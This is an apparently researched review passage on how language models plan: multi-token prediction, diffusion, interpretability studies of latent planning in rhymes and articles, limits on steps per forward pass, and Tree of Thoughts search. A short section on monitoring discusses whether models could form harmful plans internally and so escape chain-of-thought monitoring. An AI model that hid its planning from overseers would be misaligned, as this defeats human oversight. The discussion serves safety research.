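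Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on path-star graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples.

Huang and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs whose arms have three nodes: start, middle and goal. At the start node, the second head is trained to predict the goal, which is in the prompt. This directly trains the first layer to pick out the goal. The second layer can then find the node that links to the goal, which is the correct next step. With next-token prediction alone, the first layer's training signal comes only through the second layer, and neither layer is useful until the other works. They proved that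 multi-token training produces this backward method in the simplified model, and they found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms.

Blocking the cheat doesn't fully explain why multi-token prediction helps. Huang and colleagues also used a tree that forks at every step before the goal, so the previous node never determines the next one. Models trained with next-token prediction then began to learn the task, and improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or network size was limited.

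The gain depends heavily on the task. On Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with varying targets, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 60.3% to 64.9%. On 3-SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds, the same change raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%.

This remedy has also been used beyond puzzles. Huang and colleagues cite Gloeckle and colleagues (2024) as evidence of substantial gains in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek used a form of multi-token prediction to train DeepSeek-V3. Such gains may not come from better planning. A model could also write better code because it had learned more about which symbols tend to occur together.

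The extra targets can also do harm. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three methods that add token targets significantly worsened next-token prediction in a test on stories. The paper's own method trains the network to predict its next internal state instead of additional tokens. It solved close to 100% of path-star graphs for every shape tested.

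Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that multi-token prediction can teach a model routes that don't exist. They trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurs in the data. They call such shortcuts structural hallucinations. To reduce them, they added penalties that tie each multi-step prediction to the internal state the network actually reaches at that step. They report that this reduced illegal moves on artificial graphs and on real taxi routes in Manhattan. Finding routes in a city is closer to practical use than finding paths through a star-shaped graph of random numbers, but it is still a search for paths on a graph.

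### Putting the future into the training text

Thankaraj and colleagues changed the training data but not the network or the training method. In half of the training examples, they copied a passage from later in the text, put it between special markers and inserted it at an earlier point. For a path-star graph, the inserted passage might be the third and fourth nodes of the path, placed just before the model has to write the second. The model learns to state a later part of the answer first and then write the steps that lead to it. When answering, it can either generate a later passage first in this way or write normally.

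With two, five or 20 arms of five nodes, this raised the accuracy of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from chance to 100%, even when it wrote normally and stated no goal. With two arms of ten nodes, accuracy stayed at 50% when the model wrote normally, but rose to 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate goal. The 91% came from training that copied passages of random length and position. Accuracy was 57% when the training always copied the same part of the path.

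The second test used written traces of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable points in a network. On the largest problems, with 15 points, accuracy rose from 27% to 51% when the model wrote a goal first, and to 48% when it didn't. A trace contains many places to go wrong, so this result is better evidence about longer tasks than a test with a single fork.

The method did less for ordinary prose. Thankaraj and colleagues used it to fine-tune a model on 300,000 short children's stories, then used GPT-4 to compare the model's stories with those of an ordinary model. When the new model was told which sentence to work towards, GPT-4 preferred its stories 77% of the time over those of an ordinary model that got examples in its prompt. When neither model had a stated goal, GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories 40% of the time. The training made the model easier to steer, but its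 unguided stories were worse by this measure. Thankaraj and colleagues describe their experiments as small and limited to artificial or constrained settings.

### Looking ahead without writing

A copied goal takes up visible text and commits the model to particular words. Latent lookahead serves a similar purpose using the network's internal states. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Thinking into the Future* with a four-by-four Sudoku, in which every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. One empty cell could hold 1 or 3 based on its row and column, but a later cell can only hold 3. Looking at the later cell first shows that the earlier one must hold 1.

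At a chosen point, usually just after the question, the model feeds its final internal state back in as if it were another token, and repeats this a set number of times. Training requires the first state to predict the next token of the answer, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The states can all influence one another, so information about a later cell can change the prediction for an earlier one. The model writes a token only after this process. Unlike in ordinary multi-token prediction, the extra computation also happens when the model is answering.

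Noci and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on four types of puzzles. For comparison, they trained one model in the ordinary way and gave another the same number of blank "pause" tokens, which add computation but no training in looking ahead. The task in ProsQA is to find which of two nodes a starting node connects to.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
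|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7×7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Extra computation explains only part of the improvement, since pause tokens helped less on every task and not at all on full-size Sudoku. A deeper ordinary transformer, with 32 layers, also fell short, reaching only 80% on the small Sudoku. However, the improvement on mazes was slight, and most full-size Sudoku puzzles remained unsolved.

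The gains have not carried over to pretrained language models. Noci and colleagues used the method to fine-tune two small models, Olmo 2 with one billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with half a billion, and tested them on mathematics and logic. The results were mixed, and overall the method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead after conventional pretraining. Noci and colleagues suggest introducing the method during pretraining instead, but this takes a lot of computation because each training step needs several passes through the network.

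### Filling in text in any order

A text diffusion model is trained to restore randomly masked tokens from the unmasked tokens on either side. To write an answer, it starts with every position masked and fills them in over several rounds, often beginning with the tokens it predicts with the highest probability instead of working from left to right. In a path-star graph, it could fill in the node next to the goal first and work back to the fork.

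Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, compared left-to-right models with a diffusion model on a graph with one correct path and one false branch. They varied how many nodes the model had to look ahead to tell the branches apart. They also made the task symmetrical, so reversing the path would only move the difficulty elsewhere. With 50,000 examples and a network of six million parameters, the left-to-right models succeeded when they had to look ahead no more than one node and did little better than guessing beyond that, while the diffusion model was perfect at every distance tested.

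More data helped the left-to-right models, but the amount they needed grew exponentially with the distance. Enlarging the network to 1.5 billion parameters with the same data still left some distances unsolved, while a fine-tuned LLaMA with seven billion parameters solved them all. This agrees with the result from the larger Llama 3.2. Next-token training can sometimes produce the required lookahead, but it takes much more data or a much larger model.

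The differences were also large on harder puzzles, where neither model used a search program. Ye and colleagues' diffusion model solved 91.5% of Countdown problems, against 45.8% for a left-to-right counterpart, and 100% of Sudokus, against 20.7%. Their training method gives extra weight to tokens that are hard for the model to predict, which may explain part of the diffusion model's advantage.

More recent work shows that success depends heavily on the order in which a model fills in the gaps. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) attributes success on the star task to the fact that finding the first node requires looking along a whole arm, while each backward step requires only one link. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a left-to-right model did no better than chance on graphs with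 five arms, while standard diffusion and two variants that work in blocks were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell to chance again when the first token of a block had to depend only on the text already fixed before it. A diffusion model that fixes the early part of an answer too soon can therefore have the same problem as a left-to-right model.

All of these diffusion results come from puzzles with short answers in a fixed format. They show that left-to-right order makes some tasks harder to learn, but they don't show whether diffusion would help a model write a long proof or a travel plan.

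### Planning something original

A path-star problem has one right answer. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that next-token training also causes trouble when many answers are acceptable and the aim is to produce new ones. One of their examples is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the riddle needs to have it in mind when choosing spies and shoes for the question.

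Their simplest task imitates this structure. A hidden graph links parents to children. The model trains on triplets, each listing two children followed by the parent they share, and then has to generate new ones. The score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. For example, if 60 of 100 outputs are valid, but 30 of those copy the training data and another 10 repeat other outputs, the score is 20%.

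Putting the parent first would make this task easy, much as reversing the path does for a path-star graph. Other tasks have no easy order. In one, the model has to produce three nodes that all link to one another, so whichever it writes first, it must already have considered the other two. Proposals to fix next-token prediction by reordering the tokens would not help with this task.

Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, on four such tasks. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training produced more original answers and less copying than ordinary training did. Diffusion models also did comparatively well. Models trained the ordinary way still learned the tasks, but less well. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as inefficient use of data, in contrast to the complete failure on path-star graphs. They also stress that their tasks involve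 a much simpler kind of novelty than real creative work.

Another of their remedies keeps next-token prediction. They put a random string in front of each training example, then gave the model a new one each time they wanted an answer. The model then gave varied answers even with greedy decoding, and did as well as with temperature sampling, or sometimes better. They suggest that temperature adds randomness one token at a time, which requires the model to keep track of many possible plans at once, while a random string at the start could let it settle on one plan before it writes anything.

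In *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, a 2026 conference talk, Raghunathan extends the argument to mathematical reasoning, where repeated attempts at a problem often contain the same errors. According to the talk's abstract, a short prefix that steers the model towards different lines of reasoning made repeated sampling four times as efficient. This gain extends beyond toy puzzles, but it comes from changing the model's input, and the model still writes the answer one token at a time.

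## Planning inside the network, before any step is written

A model that answers "an astronomer" when asked who studies the stars has to choose "an" before it writes "astronomer". In the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the work used this example to argue that next-token training itself rewards looking ahead, because a network predicts "an" better if it has already computed that the word after it starts with a vowel.

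A model that emits one token at a time may still plan at least a word beyond that token. To test this, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute during a forward pass, and then change them to see how this affects the text.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Planning is latent when it takes place in the activations, without written steps. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for it. The network must have an internal representation of a word or idea it has not yet written, and that representation must have two effects:

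- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write the planned word later on, with at least one other token in between.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for the planned one.

In the astronomer example, a representation of "astronomer" would have to cause both "astronomer" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word "is" would be the same whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning.

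Both conditions concern causes, whereas most earlier studies only tried to predict future words from a network's activations, typically by training a small classifier called a probe. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe would also predict the next numbers from the activations of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. Probes can also detect information that the network never uses.

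Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated the problem with children's stories. They gave each model the first sentence of a story and had it add a sentence that introduced a new animal. In at least some models, a probe could often predict which of four common animals was coming from the activations at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that point with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The different animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal didn't change. The sentences also showed little preparation for a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

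### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The first good causal evidence came from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

To find out, they broke the activations down into features. A feature is a component that ideally responds to a single concept, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. Researchers find features by training a second network to reproduce the output of parts of the first. The second network has a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

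When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the rhyme word and also the words before it, which no longer included the comparison introduced by "like". The experiment therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which they modelled on it. In a test on 25 poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, intervening in the same way at any token other than the line break had no effect.

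The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in the open-weight Qwen3 models. They used 458 short descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked whether each model continued with the right article. All the models usually got the more common article, "a", right, but only those with at least 14 billion parameters also consistently got "an" right. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

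In a second task, there were five dogs and four went away, and the model had to continue from "Now there". The right continuation is "is 1", so the model has to do the subtraction before it writes the verb. The smaller models got the number right but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so the difficulty of the content doesn't explain their failures.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "a" or "an", and they activated other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, the model became less likely to write a correct "an". In cases where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the same features by five made "an" much more likely. The boost also worked in the models with four and eight billion parameters, so these seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Boosting randomly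 chosen features did not help.

The "accountant" feature seems to promote the token "an" mostly through other features, rather than through a direct association between related words, which would not involve planning. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature while holding all the others fixed, which leaves only the direct route, most of the effect disappeared. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is harder to believe of "is 1 dog", where they found a similar mechanism.

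The mechanism doesn't appear everywhere it would be useful. In Spanish, a model has to choose between "el" and "la" before it writes a noun, but the Qwen3 models had few features for the planned noun, and changing those features made little difference. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time and don't use a single general mechanism.

Choosing an article requires planning only one word ahead, so a longer-range test used 985 opening lines of couplets for the models to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but it mostly worked differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It began the second line with little sign of a chosen ending. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line, which then led it to a matching word.

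Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and inserted another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. Backward planning would also require the words before the rhyme to make it easier to reach. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the new rhyme, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It was about equally likely to reach that rhyme from either line, so the changes the intervention had made to the wording had not made the rhyme easier to reach.

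In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary prose sometimes made a model write the whole phrase. This suggests that the models plan a few words ahead, much less than a whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that networks learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to predict text, because planning is hard to learn. They also think teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan, since a network that wrongly predicts "a" during training still receives the correct "an" as its next input. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from the word it chose.

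### The same test on other models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with one to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for the other. They then pushed the model from one rhyme towards the other by adding 1.5 times this difference at a single token, a technique called steering. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

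Steering also worked on questions. Pushing a model from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often, before it reached the noun. This happened in all 23 models, and Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with one billion parameters plan ahead. These results for "a" and "an" are compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's, because a planned noun can shift the odds between the two words in a small model without making "an" the more likely choice.

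The two teams do disagree about couplets. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line prepares for its rhyme by deleting the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in that word. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with the original "trick" or another word ending in "-ick" more often than expected by chance, the wording favours the rhyme. All the models produced the rhyme more often than expected by chance, including the Qwen3 models in which Hanna and Ameisen had found no strong backward planning.

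Differences between the tests could explain this. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model had another source for the rhyme, and any help from the wording would have been hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed that source, but a model could pass their test without planning if it ended the line wherever a rhyming word fit. It is therefore still unclear how much Qwen3 prepares its rhymes.

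Where the steering is applied also affects how well it tests for planning. All 23 models responded to steering at the last word of the first line. But if that word is "fright", making its activations resemble those for "fear" may only cause the model to continue as if it had read "fear". That would be evidence of memory for the first line, but not of a plan for the second. Steering at the line break is more informative because the line break doesn't rhyme with anything. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

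Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar result by another method. They trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of many sizes. In the largest model of each family, they could clearly read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced a model's activations, either at the rhyming word or at the line break, with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line used the new rhyme.

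| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the larger Gemma model used the information that the probes had found at the line break. The other models continued to rely on the rhyming word itself. In that Gemma model, the information moved from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, transferred most of it. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too wide to be due to sampling.

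### Keeping alternatives open

A planner should also compare options. None of these experiments shows a network doing that, although "rabbit" and "habit" were active together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it in small networks trained to find paths through graphs, each with two correct paths and a decoy. Before the network answered, its activations shared more information with the correct path it was not going to write than with the decoy. The ratio was 7.6 to 1 on short paths and 1.45 to 1 on longer ones, where the network made many more mistakes.

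How far ahead the activations held information about upcoming choices depended on the task. In sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens mostly determine what comes next, this information fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. In path-finding, it stayed high. On short paths, the activations held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as expected if a network works backwards from the goal. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only statistical association and did not change the activations, so their results meet neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

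### How many steps fit into one forward pass

A rhyme or a noun is a single goal, but many plans require a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis measured how many of these steps a network can learn to follow before it writes anything.

They used the path-star graphs described earlier, but the model had to write only the first node on the way to the goal, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. The number of steps equals the number of links on an arm.

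The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth, without any easier ones. They tried graphs with two, three, four, five and ten arms. They counted a depth as reached if the model beat guessing for at least one of these numbers of arms, by a margin that luck would produce at most once in 100,000 tries.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
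| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

This criterion is generous. At five steps, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters solved graphs with four or five arms but did no better than guessing with two, three or ten. The limit was abrupt for the models that the researchers trained, whose accuracy fell from almost perfect at one depth to chance at the next. Graph size did not explain the failures, since GPT-4o solved graphs of 31 nodes with ten arms of three steps but failed on graphs of 13 nodes with two arms of six.

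The top figures could be too low. GPT-5.4 reached seven steps with only examples in the prompt, because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for it, and training might raise that number. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples. The Qwen models had 2,000 or 10,000 and still reached no more than five steps, so lack of data is a less likely explanation for the limit.

Models trained on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing at those depths. But the best models trained on shallower graphs stayed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps, even though they had never trained on graphs that deep. Many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm but too far from the start, as if the network had worked back from the goal and run out of steps. Such answers made up 95% of the smaller Qwen 2.5 model's errors. On graphs with three or more arms, the small transformer's attention also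 concentrated on the path back from the goal, but only at the depths it had learned.

The limit disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the nodes from the goal back to the first step, much as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed-path test. After about 20 training updates, the Qwen models solved almost every graph, including those 20 steps deep, the deepest tested. The small transformer also solved most of these graphs, though it failed on some with many arms.

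### Learning a method and carrying it out

These ceilings help explain why earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that networks could not learn the first step on path-star graphs at all. But the shortest arms in their main results had five nodes including the start, or four steps, which is one more than the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* could learn. The networks may have failed completely only because the experiments began just above the limit.

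Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, seemed to show the opposite. Their small transformers, trained from scratch, could look at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass. They found that a trained network stored, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and merged these sets from layer to layer. If each set covers everything within two links, merging a node's set with those of the nodes at its edge covers everything within four. The next layer can reach eight, and the one after that sixteen.

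*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer can work this way. In its construction, each added layer doubles the distance over which the network can check whether the goal is reachable, so eight layers are more than enough for four steps. The small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* had eight layers but still failed at four steps, and 32 layers did not help.

Xu and colleagues conclude that networks struggle to discover the method but can carry it out once training has led them to it. A network trained only on six-step graphs has no easier cases to start from. Saparov and colleagues trained on a mix of shallow and deep problems, and Frydenlund mixed arms of different lengths, so their networks could build up from easy cases.

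Another experiment supports this view. Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write out the path from the goal, then removed the written nodes one by one during training until it had to give the first step directly. On graphs with two arms, it learned to look six steps ahead, twice as far as it had learned to look on its own. With more arms, it looked at most three steps ahead, perhaps because such a small network can't keep track of a wider graph.

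The explanation is plausible but not fully tested, because the graphs differed as well as the training, and Saparov and colleagues did not train left-to-right models on path-star graphs. Their transformers had more trouble learning to search as the graphs grew, and neither adding parameters nor letting the networks write intermediate steps solved the problem. This doesn't conflict with the 20 written steps in *The Depth Ceiling*, because a network that works backwards on a path-star graph never has to choose between branches. In most graphs it has to explore branches and abandon some, and writing the steps down doesn't remove that work.

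### Consequences for monitoring

Some developers and safety researchers hope to catch harmful plans by reading a model's chain of thought, which works only if the model has to write its plans down. Xu and colleagues argue that a low ceiling on latent planning favours such monitoring, since a model that can't work out a long plan internally has to do so in text that others can read. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen3, though they warn that such planning increases with model size. But real tasks often offer shortcuts that path-star graphs lack, and a harmful plan might need fewer than seven steps. Training can also move some written reasoning back inside the network, as the experiment with gradually removed steps shows. The ceiling of seven comes from GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

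## Searching a tree of partial solutions

A model can work out more by writing out its steps than it can in one forward pass. On many problems, though, some of those steps don't lead to a solution, and the solver has to notice this and try others. Tree of Thoughts, a framework that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an ordinary computer program to store the partial solutions and decide which to extend. The program calls the model only to suggest next steps and to judge how promising they are.

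### Four design choices

Anyone who applies Tree of Thoughts to a task has to decide what counts as a thought, how the model proposes thoughts, how it evaluates the resulting partial solutions, and in what order the program explores them.

A thought is a short piece of text that serves as one step of a solution. It should be small enough for the model to produce several good and varied candidates, but big enough to judge. Yao and colleagues say a single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write coherently in one step.

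The program can get candidates by sending the same prompt several times and sampling an answer each time. This works well when a thought is a paragraph, because the samples will differ. When a thought is only a word or a line, the samples often repeat one another, so the program asks for a list of different thoughts in a single call.

The model can rate each state separately, with a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can also compare several states and vote for the best, which is easier when quality is hard to score alone, as with the coherence of an essay. The program can repeat either kind of call and combine the results.

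Yao and colleagues made these choices differently for each of their three main tasks:

| | Game of 24 | 5×5 crosswords | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | one equation | one word in the grid | a short plan for the passage |
| Proposals | a list from one call | lists from five calls, with confidence levels | five plans, sampled separately |
| Judgment | each state rated three times | each unfilled clue rated for whether any word still fits | five votes for the best plan |
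| Search | breadth-first, five states kept | depth-first, at most 100 steps | breadth-first, one plan kept |

Breadth-first search extends all its partial solutions by one step, keeps the best b of the results, and repeats:

```
states = [the problem]
repeat once for each step of the solution:
    candidates = []
    for each state in states:
        call the model for up to k next thoughts
        add "state + thought" to candidates for each one
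    call the model to score the candidates
    states = the b candidates with the highest scores
call the model to write an answer from the best state
```

Depth-first search follows one line of thought to its end before it tries another:

```
explore(state):
    if the state is complete:
        record its answer and return
    call the model for up to k next thoughts
    for each thought, most promising first:
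        new state = state + thought
        call the model to score the new state
        if the score is above the threshold:
            explore(new state)
```

If a new state scores too low, the program prunes it, skipping everything that could follow from it. When the loop runs out of thoughts, the program backtracks to the previous state and tries the next thought there. The breadth-first version never backtracks, because it deletes all but the best b candidates. It resembles beam search over tokens, but it compares whole steps and ranks them by the model's judgment instead of their probability.

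### One game, step by step

Take the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13 again. Suppose the model proposes eight first moves and rates each result three times, and the program counts "sure" as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0. The first round might go like this:

| First move | Numbers left | Score out of 6 | Can it still reach 24? | Program's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 5 | yes | keep |
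| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 5 | yes | keep |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | 3 | yes | keep |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 3 | no | keep |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | 3 | no | keep |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 2 | yes | drop |
| 4 + 13 = 17 | 9, 10, 17 | 1 | no | drop |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | 0 | no | drop |

The ratings in this example are far from perfect. Two of the five surviving moves make it impossible to reach 24, and the program has dropped a move that could have won, since (19 − 13) × 4 = 24. The program can still win despite these mistakes as long as it keeps one state that can lead to 24. If it kept only one state, a single overrated move could lose the game.

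In the second round, the program asks for moves from each of the five states. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 4 and 6) and 4 + 4 = 8 (leaving 8 and 10). Two numbers allow only six moves, so the model can try them all. It should rate the first result "sure" and the second "impossible". In the third round, 4 × 6 = 24 completes the solution.

With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 made most of its errors at the first move. In a tree search, the program shows GPT-4 what remains after each candidate first move before committing to any of them.

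### Results from 2023

Yao and colleagues reported these results for GPT-4 on their hundred games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| Direct answer, revised up to ten times | 27% |
| 100 direct answers, at least one right | 33% |
| 100 chains of thought, at least one right | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, one state kept | 45% |
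| Tree of Thoughts, five states kept | 74% |

The two "at least one right" rows measure coverage, which equals accuracy only if a perfect checker picks out the right answer. The revision method also had outside help, because the program flagged the model's wrong equations. Tree of Thoughts beat them all when it kept five states. Proposing several moves and judging where they lead raised the score from chain of thought's 4% to 45%, and keeping five states instead of one raised it to 74%.

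The same program solved only 19% of the games with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. To find out why, Yao and colleagues split the work between the two models. Proposing good moves mattered more than judging them well in this game, since the score was 64% when GPT-4 proposed the moves and GPT-3.5 judged them, but 31% when the models swapped roles.

A tree search cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for a hundred chains of thought and $0.13 for a hundred direct answers. It cost more than the chains even though the model wrote fewer tokens, about 5,500 compared with 6,700. Input can be a large expense in a tree search because every call needs its own prompt. The appendix lists 1,400 prompt tokens for the tree search, which would bring the total to only about $0.37 at GPT-4's prices at the time. About 14,000 would match the stated cost, so the listed number is probably a misprint.

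The crosswords required longer searches, with up to ten words to fill in. Yao and colleagues tested 20 puzzles and also ran the search with parts of it changed or removed:

| Method | Letters right | Words right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| With the best state it visited as output | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
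| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The difference between 20% and 5% is only three of the 20 puzzles, so the word scores are more reliable. They suggest that backtracking was essential, but the version without it was also limited to 20 steps instead of 100, which may explain part of its poor score.

Pruning helped on average but sometimes removed the correct answer. For example, GPT-4 mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda", and a search that prunes based on this judgment abandons any grid containing the word. Without pruning, the program found the full solutions to four puzzles, three of which the standard version could not solve within its limit. It output only one of the four because it had no good way to identify its best state.

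In the writing task, GPT-4 had to produce four paragraphs that ended in four given, unrelated sentences. The program sampled five plans, had the model vote for one, sampled five passages based on it and had the model vote again. GPT-4 then graded the results for coherence on a scale of 1 to 10. Tree-search passages averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 for passages written from a single plan and 6.19 for passages written directly. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, human judges who had co-written the study preferred the tree-search passage in 41 and the single-plan passage in 21, and found the other 38 pairs about equal.

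A much simpler method, having GPT-4 revise a directly written passage up to five times, raised the average score from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the score for tree search. Revising the tree-search passages raised their score to 7.91. So the results don't show that branching is better for writing than redrafting.

Gains from tree search were small on tasks GPT-4 already did well. On a hundred questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 86% with chain of thought and 90% with a simple tree search. On StrategyQA, which mostly tests general knowledge, the figures were 82% and 83%. These differences amount to four questions and one question, and could easily be due to chance.

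Yao and colleagues chose their three main tasks because GPT-4 was bad at them, and wrote that search may be unnecessary for many tasks GPT-4 already did well. They estimated that tree search can require 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a chain of thought. The two puzzles also suit search unusually well, because their moves are short and a few trial steps often reveal a dead end. So the large gains on them are weak evidence that tree search would help with most of what people use language models for.

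The need for an outside program has also shrunk since 2023. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved about three quarters of a similar set of games without one. A model may still search by trying and rejecting moves within its chain of thought, but no program has to manage the search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts scores a state once and doesn't revise the score when the search later goes well or badly. Monte Carlo tree search, which earlier programs used to play Go, updates its estimates after every attempt. It repeats four phases:

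1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program picks one child at each level until it reaches a state it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several next steps from that state, and each one becomes a new child.
3. **Evaluation.** The program estimates how good a new state is, often by continuing from it to a complete answer and scoring the result.
4. **Backup.** The program uses that score to update the value of every state on the path back to the root.

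For selection, the program usually picks the child with the highest value of

V + w · √(ln N(parent) / N(child))
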